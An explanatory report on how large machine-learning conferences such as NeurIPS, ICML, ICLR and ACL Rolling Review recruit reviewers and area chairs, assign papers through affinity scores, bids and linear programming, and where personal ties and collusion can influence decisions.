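# Personal networks and favour-trading in machine-learning conference reviewing

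## How is a paper reviewed at a large machine-learning conference?

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences. The three largest general ones are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Each takes full papers rather than abstracts, sends every paper to several researchers for peer review, and accepts roughly a quarter of submissions. The reviewers come from the same field as the authors; some know the authors, and many know each other.

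Personal ties can affect reviewing in different ways. An area chair, the researcher who oversees the reviewing of a batch of papers, may ask a specialist they trust to review one of them, which may well be the quickest way to get a competent review. A reviewer may be lenient with a friend's paper even if the two have never discussed it. Authors and reviewers may also agree to favour each other's papers, which conferences prohibit as collusion. An outsider who sees only a favourable review from a well-connected reviewer cannot tell which of these happened.

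### The people

ICML 2026 is a convenient example because its organisers published both the calendar and the headcount. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports 24,661 submissions from 76,159 authors. The conference had 17,886 reviewers, 1,728 area chairs, 251 senior area chairs and four program chairs to handle them.

Reviewers read their assigned papers, write assessments and give scores. Area chairs manage the reviewers, run the discussion and recommend acceptance or rejection. Based on the ICML figures, each area chair had about 14 papers on average. In *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience*, Mao describes handling 16 and recommending one for acceptance. Senior area chairs each oversee a group of area chairs, about seven at ICML, and try to keep their standards consistent. Program chairs run the whole process for one year and make the final decisions.

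### From upload to decision

Authors had to upload their ICML 2026 papers by 28 January to OpenReview, the web platform that NeurIPS and ICLR also use. At this point or later, the organisers can desk-reject a paper that breaks the rules on format, anonymity or content, which means they reject it without deciding on its scientific merit.

Between 27 January and 2 February, a period that overlapped with the deadline, reviewers and area chairs looked through the submissions and bid on them by stating which they would or would not like to handle. Software then matched people to papers using the bids and affinity scores, which are computed estimates of how well a reviewer's past papers fit a submission. Area chairs could inspect the matches from 8 to 11 February. ICML let them replace up to two reviewers per paper without the senior area chair's approval, but they needed it to replace more. ICML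 aimed for four reviewers per paper and required at least three good reviews.

ICML gave reviewers four weeks, until 12 March, and aimed to assign each of them five or six papers. The review form varies a little between conferences. NeurIPS (2026) asks for a written account of strengths and weaknesses, separate marks for quality, clarity, significance and originality, an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), and a rating of the reviewer's own confidence. Meanwhile, the area chair chases late reviewers and sends weak reviews back for more work. Some reviews never arrive. ICML set aside 13 to 23 March for area chairs to bring in emergency reviewers, who replace missing or inadequate reviews at short notice.

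The authors then see the reviews and reply to them. At ICML this period ran from 24 March to 7 April. At NeurIPS authors may write up to 10,000 characters in reply to each review but may not submit a revised paper. This year NeurIPS also asked area chairs to draft their meta-review (a written summary and recommendation) before the authors reply, so that authors know which objections matter.

Reviewers and authors can discuss the paper first, and then the reviewers and area chair continue without the authors. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) describes reviewers who raised their scores just to end an exchange with authors, then stayed silent or turned critical once only the area chair could read their comments. A final score therefore does not always reflect what the reviewer thought.

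ICML's area chairs had to submit their meta-reviews by 13 April. They discussed them with senior area chairs over the next five days, and authors heard the outcome on 30 April, three months after the submission deadline. At CVPR, a large computer-vision conference, each area chair also discusses their tentative decisions with two other area chairs at this stage.

Area chairs use their own judgement rather than simply averaging the reviewers' scores. *Refining the Review Cycle* (NeurIPS, 2026) tells them that their judgement "largely determines our program". ICML told area chairs to base their recommendations on the content of the reviews and not just on the numbers. NeurIPS allows an area chair to overrule even unanimous reviewers if the justification is as thorough as a full review. The 2025 NeurIPS chairs reported overrulings in both directions. Many area chairs argued for papers their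 reviewers disliked, and the program chairs often sided with them. In other cases, an area chair found a serious flaw after the authors had replied and persuaded the senior area chair, and the paper was rejected despite high ratings. Its authors had no chance to respond, since another round would have added weeks to the schedule.

A study of how much personal ties could matter should therefore examine area chairs at least as closely as reviewers. A reviewer gives one of three or four opinions on a paper, while the area chair has a say in choosing the reviewers, decides how much weight each opinion gets, and writes the recommendation. The senior area chair checks this work and oversees perhaps a hundred papers (at ICML, 24,661 papers divided by 251 senior area chairs).

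### Who knows whose name

All of these conferences use double-blind review, in which reviewers and authors do not learn each other's names. CVPR, which describes its rules most fully, also hides the names of authors and area chairs from each other, though the area chair knows who the reviewers are. Reviewers of the same paper learn each other's names only after the decision. Program chairs can see everything, and at CVPR 2026 they could not submit papers.

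The area chair needs to know the reviewers' names to replace or chase them. An emergency reviewer may also learn who the area chair is. At ICML, the area chair first emails a possible emergency reviewer personally, and the formal invitation that follows includes the area chair's name. ICML states that it is fine for the two to know each other's identity.

Double-blind review does not reliably hide authors' identities from reviewers. NeurIPS and ICML both let authors post preprints under their own names before or during review, so a reviewer who follows the subject may already have read the paper. Both tell reviewers not to look for the authors, but ICML concedes that it cannot enforce this. CVPR generally lets reviewers who recognise the authors continue if they can be impartial and have no conflict of interest. Double-blind review also only controls what the platform displays, so it cannot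 stop an author from telling a friend which paper is theirs.

A leak at ICLR 2026 was close to an accidental test of what anonymity prevents. During the discussion period, someone exploited a flaw in OpenReview to collect and release the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs for a large share of the submissions. ICLR (2026) began receiving reports of attempted collusion, threats and harassment immediately afterwards. The organisers returned all scores to their values from before the authors' replies, froze discussion and gave every paper a new area chair. The episode suggests that some people will use the names once they have them, but it is poor evidence about how ordinary colleagues behave, because many of the reported cases came from people outside the ICLR community.

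### What becomes public

After decisions, NeurIPS publishes the reviews, the meta-review and the discussion with the authors for every accepted paper. The names of reviewers, area chairs and senior area chairs stay hidden. If a paper is rejected, its authors have two weeks to choose whether to make it public under their own names, and few do. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview*, a page from an independent statistics site, has ratings for 5,526 papers, of which only 251 were rejected. In the main program alone, about 16,000 papers were rejected or withdrawn.

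ICLR is far more open than NeurIPS. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview* has ratings for 19,814 submissions, including rejected and withdrawn ones, so an outsider can compare how reviewers treated accepted and rejected papers. At NeurIPS, outsiders see almost only accepted papers, which makes the data nearly useless for checking whether some authors get in with weaker reviews than others were rejected with.

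### Conflicts of interest

The main formal barrier against personal ties is the conflict-of-interest rule, which bars people with certain relationships to an author from handling that author's paper. NeurIPS has everyone enter their relationships in an OpenReview profile, and for 2026 it recognises these:

- **A shared institution.** The system compares the last three years of both people's education and career history. Part-time consulting and sabbaticals count.
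- **Co-authorship.** Any co-author on an original research article in the last three years is a conflict. Perspective pieces do not count.
- **A PhD adviser or advisee.** NeurIPS sets no time limit on this one.
- **A family or close personal relationship.**

People may also declare an unlisted tie that would seriously compromise fairness, and may hide it from everyone except the program chairs. If the chairs doubt such a declaration, they can ask an ethics committee to investigate it confidentially, because someone could declare a false conflict to keep a paper away from an unwelcome reviewer.

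Software can apply the first two items, at least when profiles are complete, but it has much less information about friendships. Two people who shared an office five years ago and have not worked together since have no conflict under the dated rules. The same is true of people who last wrote a paper together four years ago, or who organise a workshop together every year but write no joint research papers. Old friends arguably have a "close personal relationship", but NeurIPS lets the people concerned decide what counts as close, and nobody else is likely to know if they say nothing. CVPR's definition is wider and includes joint grant proposals, people who studied under the same adviser, and any situation in which the reviewer suspects others might perceive a conflict. That last clause could cover nearly all of these ties, but it also depends on the reviewer declaring them.

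The NeurIPS conflict rule covers ties between a paper's authors and the people who handle it, but not ties between the area chair and the reviewers. An area chair can fill a vacant slot with a former student or a close friend without breaking any conflict rule, provided the new reviewer has no listed tie to the authors. There is a decent reason to allow this, since an area chair who needs a competent review within ten days will naturally turn to people who answer their emails.

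### The scale

In 2013, NeurIPS (then abbreviated NIPS) had 1,120 reviewers and 80 area chairs. In 2025, its main program needed 20,518 reviewers and 1,663 area chairs, close to twenty times as many of each. Submissions to NeurIPS more than doubled, from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, and submissions to ICML nearly quadrupled between 2023 and 2026.

ICLR 2026 received 19,525 valid submissions, and 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews of them, a little over four per reviewer. ICLR reports an acceptance rate of 27.4% of all valid submissions. Over 5,000 of those submissions were withdrawn, and about 39% of the papers that reached a decision were accepted.

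The strain is clearest at ACL Rolling Review (ARR), a shared service that reviews papers for computational linguistics conferences. *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026) reports that between the January and May cycles, submissions rose by 62%, reviewers rose by 23%, and the number of qualified area chairs rose by nine.

| Conference or cycle | Submissions | Reviewers | Area chairs |
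|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025, main program | 21,575 | 20,518 | 1,663 |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 18,054 | – |
| ICML 2026 (Kim and colleagues) | 24,661 | 17,886 | 1,728 |
| ACL Rolling Review, January 2026 | 10,518 | 8,633 | 1,415 |
| ACL Rolling Review, May 2026 | 17,087 | 10,636 | 1,424 |

As a conference grows, favours between friends probably become harder to arrange but also harder to detect. Eighty area chairs could mostly know one another, at least by reputation, which would help them favour their friends but also notice when others did the same. With 1,663 area chairs, no one person's acquaintances make up much of the reviewer pool (everyone who has agreed, or is obliged, to review that year). But the program chairs can no longer vouch for most of the people they appoint, and the NeurIPS chairs say they could not even check by hand every paper whose decision looked out of line with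 its scores.

### What an acceptance is worth

In computer science a conference paper is usually the final publication, whereas in most sciences a conference talk is a step towards a journal article. Kim and colleagues note that researchers often regard the leading conferences as equal to journals or more prestigious. They also describe peer review as shaping researchers' careers, funding and later opportunities. A single decision can matter a great deal to a doctoral student, who may have only a handful of papers to show when looking for a first job. Hiring or promotion committees that cannot judge the work in detail can still recognise the name of the conference. Rejection means waiting for another deadline and several more months of review, during which someone else may publish the same idea.

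Most reviewers have papers of their own in the same round, largely by design. There are so many submissions that organisers require authors to review in return for having their papers reviewed. They call this reciprocal reviewing, a term that has nothing to do with trading favours. At ICML, authors must name one of themselves as a reviewer for each submission unless it qualifies for an exemption, and anyone with four or more submissions must normally review as well. Because reviewers are also authors, organisers can penalise them through their own papers. NeurIPS can reject the papers of a grossly negligent reviewer, and its chairs did so in 11 cases in 2025.

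Authors who review competing papers gain little by marking them down. NeurIPS tells reviewers that they need not match the conference's acceptance rate, and the 2025 chairs said that space in the venue played a negligible part in their decisions, so rejecting one paper out of 21,575 barely improves the chances of the reviewer's own. Reviewers may gain more by helping a particular paper, because one friendly review out of three or four can get a borderline paper accepted, and its author may be reviewing for the same conference next year.

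## How does someone become a reviewer or an area chair?

Researchers become conference reviewers because they are invited, because they volunteer, or because they submitted a paper and the rules require them to review. In 2014 NIPS (now NeurIPS) still invited all its reviewers. Large conferences now draft many reviewers from among submitting authors, but they choose area chairs more personally.

### Invitation: NIPS 2014

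The best-documented case of recruitment by invitation is NIPS 2014. Its program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, wanted 1,400 reviewers and 100 area chairs, up from 1,120 and 80 the year before. They expected about 10% more submissions and planned to send about 10% of papers to two separate sets of reviewers as an experiment.

The 2014 program chairs recruited area chairs first. The previous year's program chairs told them how the 2013 submissions were divided among subjects, and they used this to estimate how many area chairs each subject needed. By mid-January they had a list of 99 candidates. Most had worked, directly or indirectly, with one of the program chairs, and the others had long records of organising workshops and leading research in their subjects. Fifty-six accepted. A second list of 57 names yielded another 36, and in April the program chairs found three more for subjects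 that were still short, bringing the total to 95.

Area chairs were generally people a program chair knew personally. Cortes and Lawrence wanted strong publication records, sound judgement about what NIPS should publish, and a reputation for answering promptly. The last two are hard to assess from a list of papers. They also looked beyond the conference's regulars, and 16 of the area chairs had never published there.

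Finding reviewers was messier. NIPS kept no record of who had reviewed in which year, and nobody maintained a general database of machine-learning experts, so new program chairs usually inherited only the previous year's names. Cortes and Lawrence built up their list from several places:

- **Earlier committees.** They started with the reviewers and area chairs of NIPS 2013 and of AISTATS 2012, a smaller conference on artificial intelligence and statistics that Lawrence had chaired.
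- **Former area chairs.** Senior people are busy and often decline, after which their names drop off the inherited lists. The chairs went back through the area chairs of NIPS since 2000, ICML since 2008 and AISTATS since 2011, and recovered 160 names.
- **The new area chairs.** They looked through the list and added 220 experts who were missing from it.
- **Repeat authors.** Authors with at least two NIPS papers since 2007 supplied another 325 names. The chairs had first meant to require three papers, but that would have added only 91.

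These names were still not enough, so the chairs considered nearly 700 authors who had published a single NIPS paper in 2012 or 2013. Because such an author might be a collaborator from another field with no grounding in machine learning, the chairs looked up each one by hand, using Google Scholar, personal web pages and DBLP, a computer-science bibliography. They invited some but left out many others because the published record did not show whether they were qualified and nobody had personally recommended them.

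In all, about 2,255 invitations produced 1,400 reviewers. The last few joined in July, when area chairs recruited them directly because nobody in the pool had the right expertise for particular papers.

The 220 names from the area chairs were only about a tenth of the invitations, so most reviewers got in without an area chair recommending them that year. Personal knowledge still shaped the rest of the list, because earlier chairs had presumably chosen many of the inherited names in a similar way. It mattered most for people with few publications. A student with one paper could review for NIPS if an area chair knew their work, but might well be passed over otherwise.

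### Volunteers

In 2016 NIPS asked everyone submitting a paper to name at least one of its authors who was willing to review. Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences*, report that this brought in 1,176 of the conference's 3,242 reviewers, or 36%. Seventy percent of these recruits were PhD students. An analysis of that year's scores found little difference between them and the invited reviewers, except that the recruits marked clarity slightly more harshly.

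Some conferences also let people nominate themselves or others through a form. ICLR's form for 2026 asked for the candidate's current position, how many papers they had published at the leading conferences, and when they had last reviewed for one. The program chairs made the final decisions. AISTATS and ICML also use forms to take nominations for both reviewers and area chairs, and ICML passes its area-chair nominations on to the next year's program chairs.

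NeurIPS introduced self-nomination for both roles in 2025, alongside the usual invitations. *Self-nomination for reviewing at NeurIPS 2025* (Pascanu, Chen and colleagues) gave transparency and fairness as the reasons. It asked would-be reviewers to meet several of five criteria, including a PhD in a relevant field, two first-author papers at listed venues in the past five years, and ten citations to their first-author work. Anyone whose background did not fit could explain in a text box why they were ready to review.

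The program chairs warned that they might invite only a random subset of the eligible volunteers. A random draw gives no advantage to people the chairs know, so it is arguably fairer than choosing familiar names. But invitations outside the draw continued as before, so a well-connected researcher did not have to enter it.

### Conscripts

Volunteers could not keep pace with submissions, so conferences increasingly turned to reciprocal reviewing. *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, presents this as a way for authors to give back to the community that reviews their papers.

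Early versions of the rule were easy to exploit. From April 2024, ACL Rolling Review required one author of each submission to volunteer as a reviewer. *Changes to reviewer volunteering requirement and incentives in May 2025 cycle* (2025) reports that some large laboratories named the same senior author on all their papers, and so received far more reviewing than they contributed. For three cycles, the organisers asked prolific authors to take on a proportionate share, but the calculations became too complicated, partly because people in a large laboratory may not know about all of its submissions. In May 2025, the organisers abandoned this approach and followed CVPR in requiring every qualified author to review.

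The rules differ in whom they oblige to review and in how much experience they demand:

| Conference or cycle | Who has to review | Minimum record |
|---|---|---|
| ACL Rolling Review, May 2025 | Any qualified author, if asked | Two papers at main computational linguistics venues, plus one more in the ACL Anthology (the field's online archive, which is wider than those venues) or at a major machine-learning venue |
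| ICML 2026 | One author per submission, and anyone with four or more submissions | Primary author of two peer-reviewed papers |
| ICLR 2027 | One author per submission, and anyone with three or more submissions | One accepted paper at a listed venue |

ICLR's list covers the main conferences and journals in machine learning, language, vision and robotics. The author who reviews for a submission must review at least three papers, and anyone with three or more submissions must review at least six. A paper with no qualified author is exempt, but each person may appear on only one exempt paper.

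ICLR found that about 20% of its 2026 submissions had no author on the final reviewing committee. The organisers desk-rejected a quarter of these papers, and the ones that went to full review were accepted at about half the rate of papers with an author on the committee. The share of submissions with no qualified author under the 2027 definition would be somewhat different, since some authors may have had the required publications but not served on the committee.

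That gap could mean that newcomers submit weaker papers, or that reviewers favour insiders. ICLR believes the first explanation, and says that many of these submissions were clearly of low quality or written by AI, though it also accepted many excellent ones. The number of desk rejections supports this explanation, because organisers make those decisions without relying on reviewers' opinions of the science. Reviewers could still have favoured insiders among the papers that were not desk-rejected.

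ACL Rolling Review has since gone further than ICLR. In its May 2026 cycle, 38% of submissions came from authors with no available publication record. The *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026) therefore guarantees review, from October 2026, only to papers that bring a qualified "service contributor", someone who will serve as a reviewer or chair in that cycle. The other papers enter a lottery for the remaining capacity, and the organisers desk-reject those not selected. They considered allowing newcomers one free submission each but decided they lacked the capacity, because most authors in this group were submitting only one paper anyway.

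The service contributor need not be an author. Authors who need more contributors can "leverage their networks", in the policy's words. An outsider who agrees must know the paper, vouch that it is ready for a top conference, and take on up to five reviews on its behalf. ACL Rolling Review also requires contributors to find their own qualified substitute if an emergency stops them from finishing.

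This is a lot to ask of a stranger. A student whose adviser has published in the field can probably supply a contributor easily, while someone at a university with no such researchers may have to rely on the lottery. The policy replaces the program chairs' contacts with the authors' contacts, which now affect whether some newcomers' papers are reviewed at all. ACL Rolling Review has tried to reduce this problem by broadening its qualifications and letting people with strong reviewing records apply for manual approval. It also plans to match newcomers with mentors. ICLR's rule has a different weakness, because qualified researchers may lend their names to papers they did not work on.

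### Testing people instead of their records

Invitations, self-nomination and reciprocal reviewing all rely on a person's contacts or publications as a proxy for whether they can write a good review. At ICML 2020, Stelmakh and colleagues tried testing this ability directly by asking people to write a review.

The researchers collected 19 unpublished papers from colleagues and advertised for reviewers among master's students and junior PhD students, using mailing lists at five leading US universities. Two hundred people signed up. The researchers gave 187 of them one paper each, and 134 returned a review. The colleagues who had written 14 of the papers commented on the reviews they received, and the researchers also read the reviews, with help from an outside expert on two papers. They invited the 52 people whose reviews had impressed everyone who read them to review for ICML, and all 52 accepted.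 Only 12% of them would have met ICML's ordinary standard for volunteers, which was two papers at top venues and some previous reviewing.

Each newcomer then reviewed three real ICML submissions as an extra fourth reviewer. They had a senior researcher to answer questions, examples of how to lead a discussion, and a few more reminders than other reviewers got. They also received corrections to their first drafts, many of which discussed the authors rather than the paper.

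ICML's area chairs rated reviews from 1 (below expectations) to 3 (above expectations) without knowing which group a reviewer belonged to. The newcomers averaged 2.26 and the ordinary pool of 3,012 reviewers averaged 2.08. Within the ordinary pool, reviewers invited by the program chairs averaged 2.11 and those who nominated themselves averaged 2.02. The newcomers also wrote longer reviews, about 4,800 characters compared with 2,900, and were more likely to join the discussion afterwards.

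There are several reasons not to conclude that beginners make better reviewers. The newcomers had three papers each to review, while ordinary reviewers had more than five. The papers also suited the newcomers better, since they had bid positively on 99% of their assigned papers, compared with 88% for ordinary reviewers. People may try harder the first time they review, and area chairs may have mistaken the length of the newcomers' reviews for quality. The newcomers were also both selected and mentored, so it is unclear which helped.

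Attending a famous university does not seem to explain the result, since ordinary reviewers from the same five universities averaged only 2.11. But the experiment only tested the method on students at those universities, so it is much better evidence that conferences overlook capable reviewers than that they could use this method to find them worldwide.

The selection took one organiser two to four days, plus a few hours from the program chairs, and the mentoring took about half an area chair's workload. Stelmakh and colleagues thought they could expand the scheme to several hundred reviewers. That would be a useful addition to a pool of 18,000 but could not replace the other routes.

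### Area chairs

Conferences cannot draft area chairs as freely as they draft reviewers, because the job requires more experience. ICML asks that area chairs be at least as senior as an assistant professor or the industry equivalent, have substantial reviewing experience, and know several major areas of machine learning.

Pascanu and colleagues gave more exact criteria for self-nominated area chairs at NeurIPS 2025, of which candidates should ideally meet several:

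- five papers as last author at major conferences in the past five years (the last author usually leads the research group);
- ten papers at those conferences in the candidate's area of expertise;
- service as an area chair at least twice in a row;
- service as a reviewer at least five times in a row.

The third item clearly favours people whom earlier program chairs picked. The first favours people who run a group, and may count against experienced researchers in companies or junior posts whose names appear elsewhere in the author list.

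The NeurIPS 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a view rather than report new results, chose area chairs only from people who nominated themselves. In *Soliciting self-nominations for area chairs for the NeurIPS 2026 position paper track*, Lu, Rügamer and Lazar suggested that candidates have three to five papers as last author and two years of experience as a reviewer or area chair, but said that people could qualify without these. They also asked readers to forward the form to suitable colleagues, so contacts could still affect who heard about the role.

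ACL Rolling Review comes closest to choosing area chairs by rule. Its *Incentives 2026* (2025) required all authors in the January 2026 cycle to register as reviewers or area chairs, and the organisers then assigned work according to qualifications. The 2025 criteria for area chairs were six papers at suitable venues, extensive reviewing experience, and either a PhD or a main-conference paper more than five years old. The editors-in-chief still personally appoint the senior area chairs, according to ACL Rolling Review's *Peer review process participants*.

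At the other conferences, program chairs still have wide discretion. Published criteria and open forms let more people apply, but they don't determine how the chairs choose between two qualified candidates, one they have worked with and one they have never heard of.

### Is a personal recommendation worth having?

A recommendation can include information that is missing from a publication list. Cortes and Lawrence wanted reviewers who could judge whether a paper would matter to the wider field, as well as whether its mathematics was right. Someone who has organised a workshop with a candidate may have a good idea of whether the candidate can do this, and will know whether they meet deadlines. It is also quick to ask someone you already know.

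The evidence that invited reviewers are more reliable is mixed. In the ICML 2020 data, 79% of invited reviewers had submitted at least one review by the first extended deadline, compared with 84% of self-nominated reviewers. But invited reviewers later joined the discussion of 60% of their papers, compared with 54% for self-nominated reviewers, and area chairs rated their reviews slightly higher. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of a recommendation, because the program chairs also invited people for their experience or for good reviewing at NeurIPS the year before.

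The main drawback of recruiting by recommendation is that people can only recommend those they know, whom they tend to meet in the same laboratories and at the same workshops. A capable researcher in a country with few machine-learning groups, or a student with an obscure adviser, is therefore less likely to have anyone to vouch for them. This can happen without any wish to exclude, as with the authors whom the NIPS 2014 chairs left out. How much it affects particular regions is unclear, since neither the NIPS 2014 nor the ICML 2020 figures are broken down by country.

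An area chair who recommends former students and collaborators brings in people who probably share the chair's taste in research. That shared taste could help some papers and hurt others even if nobody does anyone a favour.

Publication rules also exclude people, because a researcher must first get papers past the existing reviewers. ICLR concedes that its 2027 limits may constrain established researchers who have published outside its list of venues. ACL Rolling Review defends its requirement by saying that reviewers from elsewhere may judge papers by another community's standards. But researchers can at least read a published rule, see what they lack and object to it, whereas someone no area chair thought of will probably never find out.

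For ordinary reviewers, a personal invitation now matters much less than it did in 2014. A researcher with a couple of papers can often join the pool by submitting another, and may find it hard to opt out. When ACL Rolling Review ran short of reviewers in May 2026, it lowered its threshold for reviewers and assigned more reviewing to authors with several submissions.

Personal choice matters more in appointing area chairs and in how they find reviewers for the papers they handle. NeurIPS still makes area chairs responsible for recommending reviewers. At ICML, they can bring in an emergency reviewer from outside the pool with the senior area chair's help. NeurIPS has, however, forbidden reviewers to pass assigned papers to students or colleagues, because it cannot check the conflicts of interest of people who are not in its system. ACL Rolling Review allowed this in 2025, provided that the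 official reviewer mentored the person doing the work.

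## Who decides which reviewer gets which paper?

At large conferences, software proposes which reviewers get which papers, and area chairs can usually change the assignments. They have the most freedom late in the process, when a review is missing and someone has to write one within days.

Nobody could do the whole job by hand, since ICML 2026 alone had about 441 million possible pairs of paper and reviewer.

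### How the software makes the match

The software starts with affinity scores, which OpenReview's guide *How to Compute Affinity Scores Manually* defines as numbers between 0 and 1. Older systems compared how often distinctive words occurred in the submission and in the reviewer's own papers. Current ones, according to *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026), use language models that turn each text into a list of numbers, so that papers on similar subjects get similar lists. An affinity score therefore measures whether a reviewer works on the submission's subject, not whether they are careful or fair.

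Reviewers then bid on papers. They browse titles and abstracts, usually filtered by subject, and mark papers on a scale from eager to unwilling. Bidding can be hasty. In *NeurIPS 2024 Area Chair Experience*, Mao (2024) recalls usually having time to read only the titles when bidding as a reviewer in earlier years. Many submissions get very few positive bids.

The organisers combine the affinity score and the bid into a single weight for each pair, and they do this in different ways. For NeurIPS 2024, Xu, Fang and colleagues (2024) converted each bid to a number and added it to the affinity score. For the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Paper–Reviewer Assignment for AAAI 2026*, raised the score to a power that depended on the bid. Raising a number between 0 and 1 to a small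 power makes it larger, so a keen reviewer gains a lot:

| Bid | Power | What a score of 0.30 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Eager | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Willing | 0.4 | 0.62 |
| In a pinch | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| No bid | 1 | 0.30 |
| Not willing | 20 | almost 0 |

The two methods differ most for reviewers whose past work has nothing to do with the paper. Under AAAI's formula, a score of zero stays at zero whatever the bid, while under the NeurIPS formula a strong enough bid can make up for it. In 2024, some NeurIPS reviewers with an affinity score of zero got papers because they had bid "Very High" on them.

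Finally, the software rules out every pair with a conflict of interest and looks for the assignment with the largest total weight. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Scalable and Robust Paper Assignment*, give the standard form of the problem:

$$\text{maximise} \quad \sum_{p}\sum_{r} S_{p,r}\,x_{p,r}$$

subject to

$$\sum_{r} x_{p,r} = \ell_p \quad \text{for every paper } p$$

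$$\sum_{p} x_{p,r} \le u_r \quad \text{for every reviewer } r$$

$$x_{p,r} = 0 \quad \text{for every pair } (p,r) \text{ in } F$$

The symbols mean the following:

- $p$ is a paper and $r$ is a reviewer, and the sums in the first line run over all of them.
- $S_{p,r}$ is the weight of the pair, built from the affinity score and the bid.
- $x_{p,r}$ is 1 if reviewer $r$ gets paper $p$, and 0 if not.
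- $\ell_p$ is the number of reviews that paper $p$ needs.
- $u_r$ is the largest number of papers that reviewer $r$ can take.
- $F$ is the set of pairs with a conflict of interest.

The software can assign papers using linear programming, a standard method that handles large problems well. This works because, even if the method is allowed to give a reviewer a fraction of a paper, there is always a best solution without fractions. OpenReview's default matching works this way. NeurIPS 2024 and AAAI 2026 also added some randomness to the assignment to make it harder for anyone to count on getting a particular paper.

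### A small example

Suppose papers P and Q need one reviewer each, and reviewers A, B and C can take at most one paper each. The weights are:

| Reviewer | Weight for P | Weight for Q |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.50 |

A is the best reviewer for both papers but can only take one. If A gets P, the best remaining reviewer for Q is C, and the total is 0.80 + 0.50 = 1.30. If A gets Q, B can take P, and the total is 0.70 + 0.65 = 1.35. No other combination has a higher total, so the software assigns A to Q and B to P.

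If C bids on P and the bid raises C's weight for that paper from 0.30 to 0.70, giving P to C and Q to A now scores 1.40. C therefore displaces B, although B is as well suited to the paper as before. Any weight above 0.65 would have been enough. If C's score without a bid is 0.30, then under AAAI's formula C would get the paper with an eager bid but not with a willing one.

C may have a good reason to bid, such as having just started working on P's subject without having published on it yet. In that case, the bid adds information that the affinity score misses. C may also be a friend of P's author. The software gives the bid the same weight either way, so people who want to review a friend's paper have an incentive to manipulate their bids.

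The example also shows how changing a match by hand can harm another paper. An area chair who handles only P might notice that A would be a better reviewer than B and want to replace B with A. P would gain 0.15, but Q would get C instead of A and lose 0.20. If another area chair handles Q, the one making the change may never notice the loss.

### How much do bids matter in practice?

Bids gave reviewers a good deal of control over which papers they received at both AAAI 2026 and NeurIPS 2024. Cui and colleagues report that over half of the 16,010 AAAI reviewers who bid positively on at least one paper received only papers they had bid on. The organisers had chosen the assignment algorithm partly to resist manipulated bids. Xu and colleagues found that most assigned reviewer-paper pairs at NeurIPS had a "Very High" bid and none had a negative one.

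In 2025, the NeurIPS program chairs relied less on bids and more on OpenReview's matching system, after seeing evidence of collusion rings and fake reviewer accounts. They thought the change had probably added other kinds of noise to the reviews, and it gave them more work in comparing decisions across papers, but they considered the trade-off worthwhile.

### What area chairs can change

OpenReview lets each conference decide whether area chairs may change reviewer assignments. According to its guide *How to enable Reviewer Reassignment for Area Chairs*, organisers can allow changes to the proposed assignments before they take effect, to the final ones, or to both.

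CVPR asks its area chairs to suggest reviewers before it assigns them. For the 2026 conference, area chairs had from 27 November to 5 December to suggest reviewers for each of their papers, and the program chairs released the assignments on 15 December. CVPR advised area chairs to browse the paper and consider the related work it cites and other work they knew of, rather than simply take the names at the top of OpenReview's ranking. It also asked for a mix of institutions and regions. The program chairs said they intended to follow the suggestions "where possible". ICLR has also asked for suggestions, but its *Area Chair Guidelines* for 2025 let area chairs skip this step and leave the choice to the software.

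This is a sensible way to find specialists whom the software has missed, but area chairs will probably think first of people they have met. CVPR's request for variety should stop an area chair from choosing all of a paper's reviewers from one laboratory, but the area chair could still suggest a friend at each of three universities.

ICML area chairs can change a paper's reviewers after the initial matching. In OpenReview, they can remove a reviewer with a click and sort possible replacements by affinity score or bid. ICML limits them to two substitutions per paper without approval because the original assignments "attempt to balance a number of concerns", but two substitutions still replace half of a four-person panel.

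AISTATS sets no such limit in its 2026 instructions. Its *Area Chair (AC) Guidelines* (2025) make area chairs responsible for recruiting experts and ensuring that each paper has four suitable reviewers with diverse perspectives. The guidelines also recommend securing experts early to reduce the number of misjudged papers.

ACL Rolling Review is stricter at this stage. Its *ARR Area Chair Guidelines* (2024) let area chairs choose only from people already in the reviewer pool, and they must ask the editors-in-chief to add anyone else. Each paper must have exactly three reviewers, at least one of whom is no longer a student, and nobody should exceed their maximum load. The area chair must also check that the reviewers come from different institutions and places. Resubmitted papers normally go back to their previous reviewers unless the authors ask for new ones. If a previous reviewer has left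 the pool, the area chair emails them personally to ask whether they would return for that one paper.

Area chairs can change a match, but they may not do so often. Mao, an engineer who was an area chair for the first time at NeurIPS 2024, received 13 papers, each with four automatically assigned reviewers. Mao found it hard to judge whether these were the right people without reading at least the abstract and looking up each reviewer's publications, and concluded that the algorithm had done "a pretty good job". With 52 assignments to check, a busy area chair could easily decide to leave them unchanged.

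Area chairs sometimes have an idea of who wrote a paper. After ICML 2026, Mao believed that the one paper recommended for acceptance came from a laboratory or team whose work had appeared in earlier batches at several conferences. Mao may have been wrong, and says only that this team's papers are usually good. But an area chair who can guess who wrote a paper can also choose reviewers with those authors in mind.

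### Finding a reviewer at the last minute

Area chairs have to replace missing reviews quickly. CVPR's reviews were due on 12 January 2026, and it wanted emergency reviewers in place by 14 January. ACL Rolling Review expects an emergency review within a day. NeurIPS's 2026 emergency review period ran from 6 to 13 July. Koniusz, Chen and colleagues complained in *Responsible Reviewing Initiative for NeurIPS 2025* that poor communication between reviewers and area chairs often delays the search for a replacement.

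Most people asked to supply a missing review decline. Mao's rough estimate for NeurIPS 2024 was nine out of ten. At that rate, an area chair would need to send about ten invitations for each missing review, and friends and former colleagues are presumably more likely than strangers to agree.

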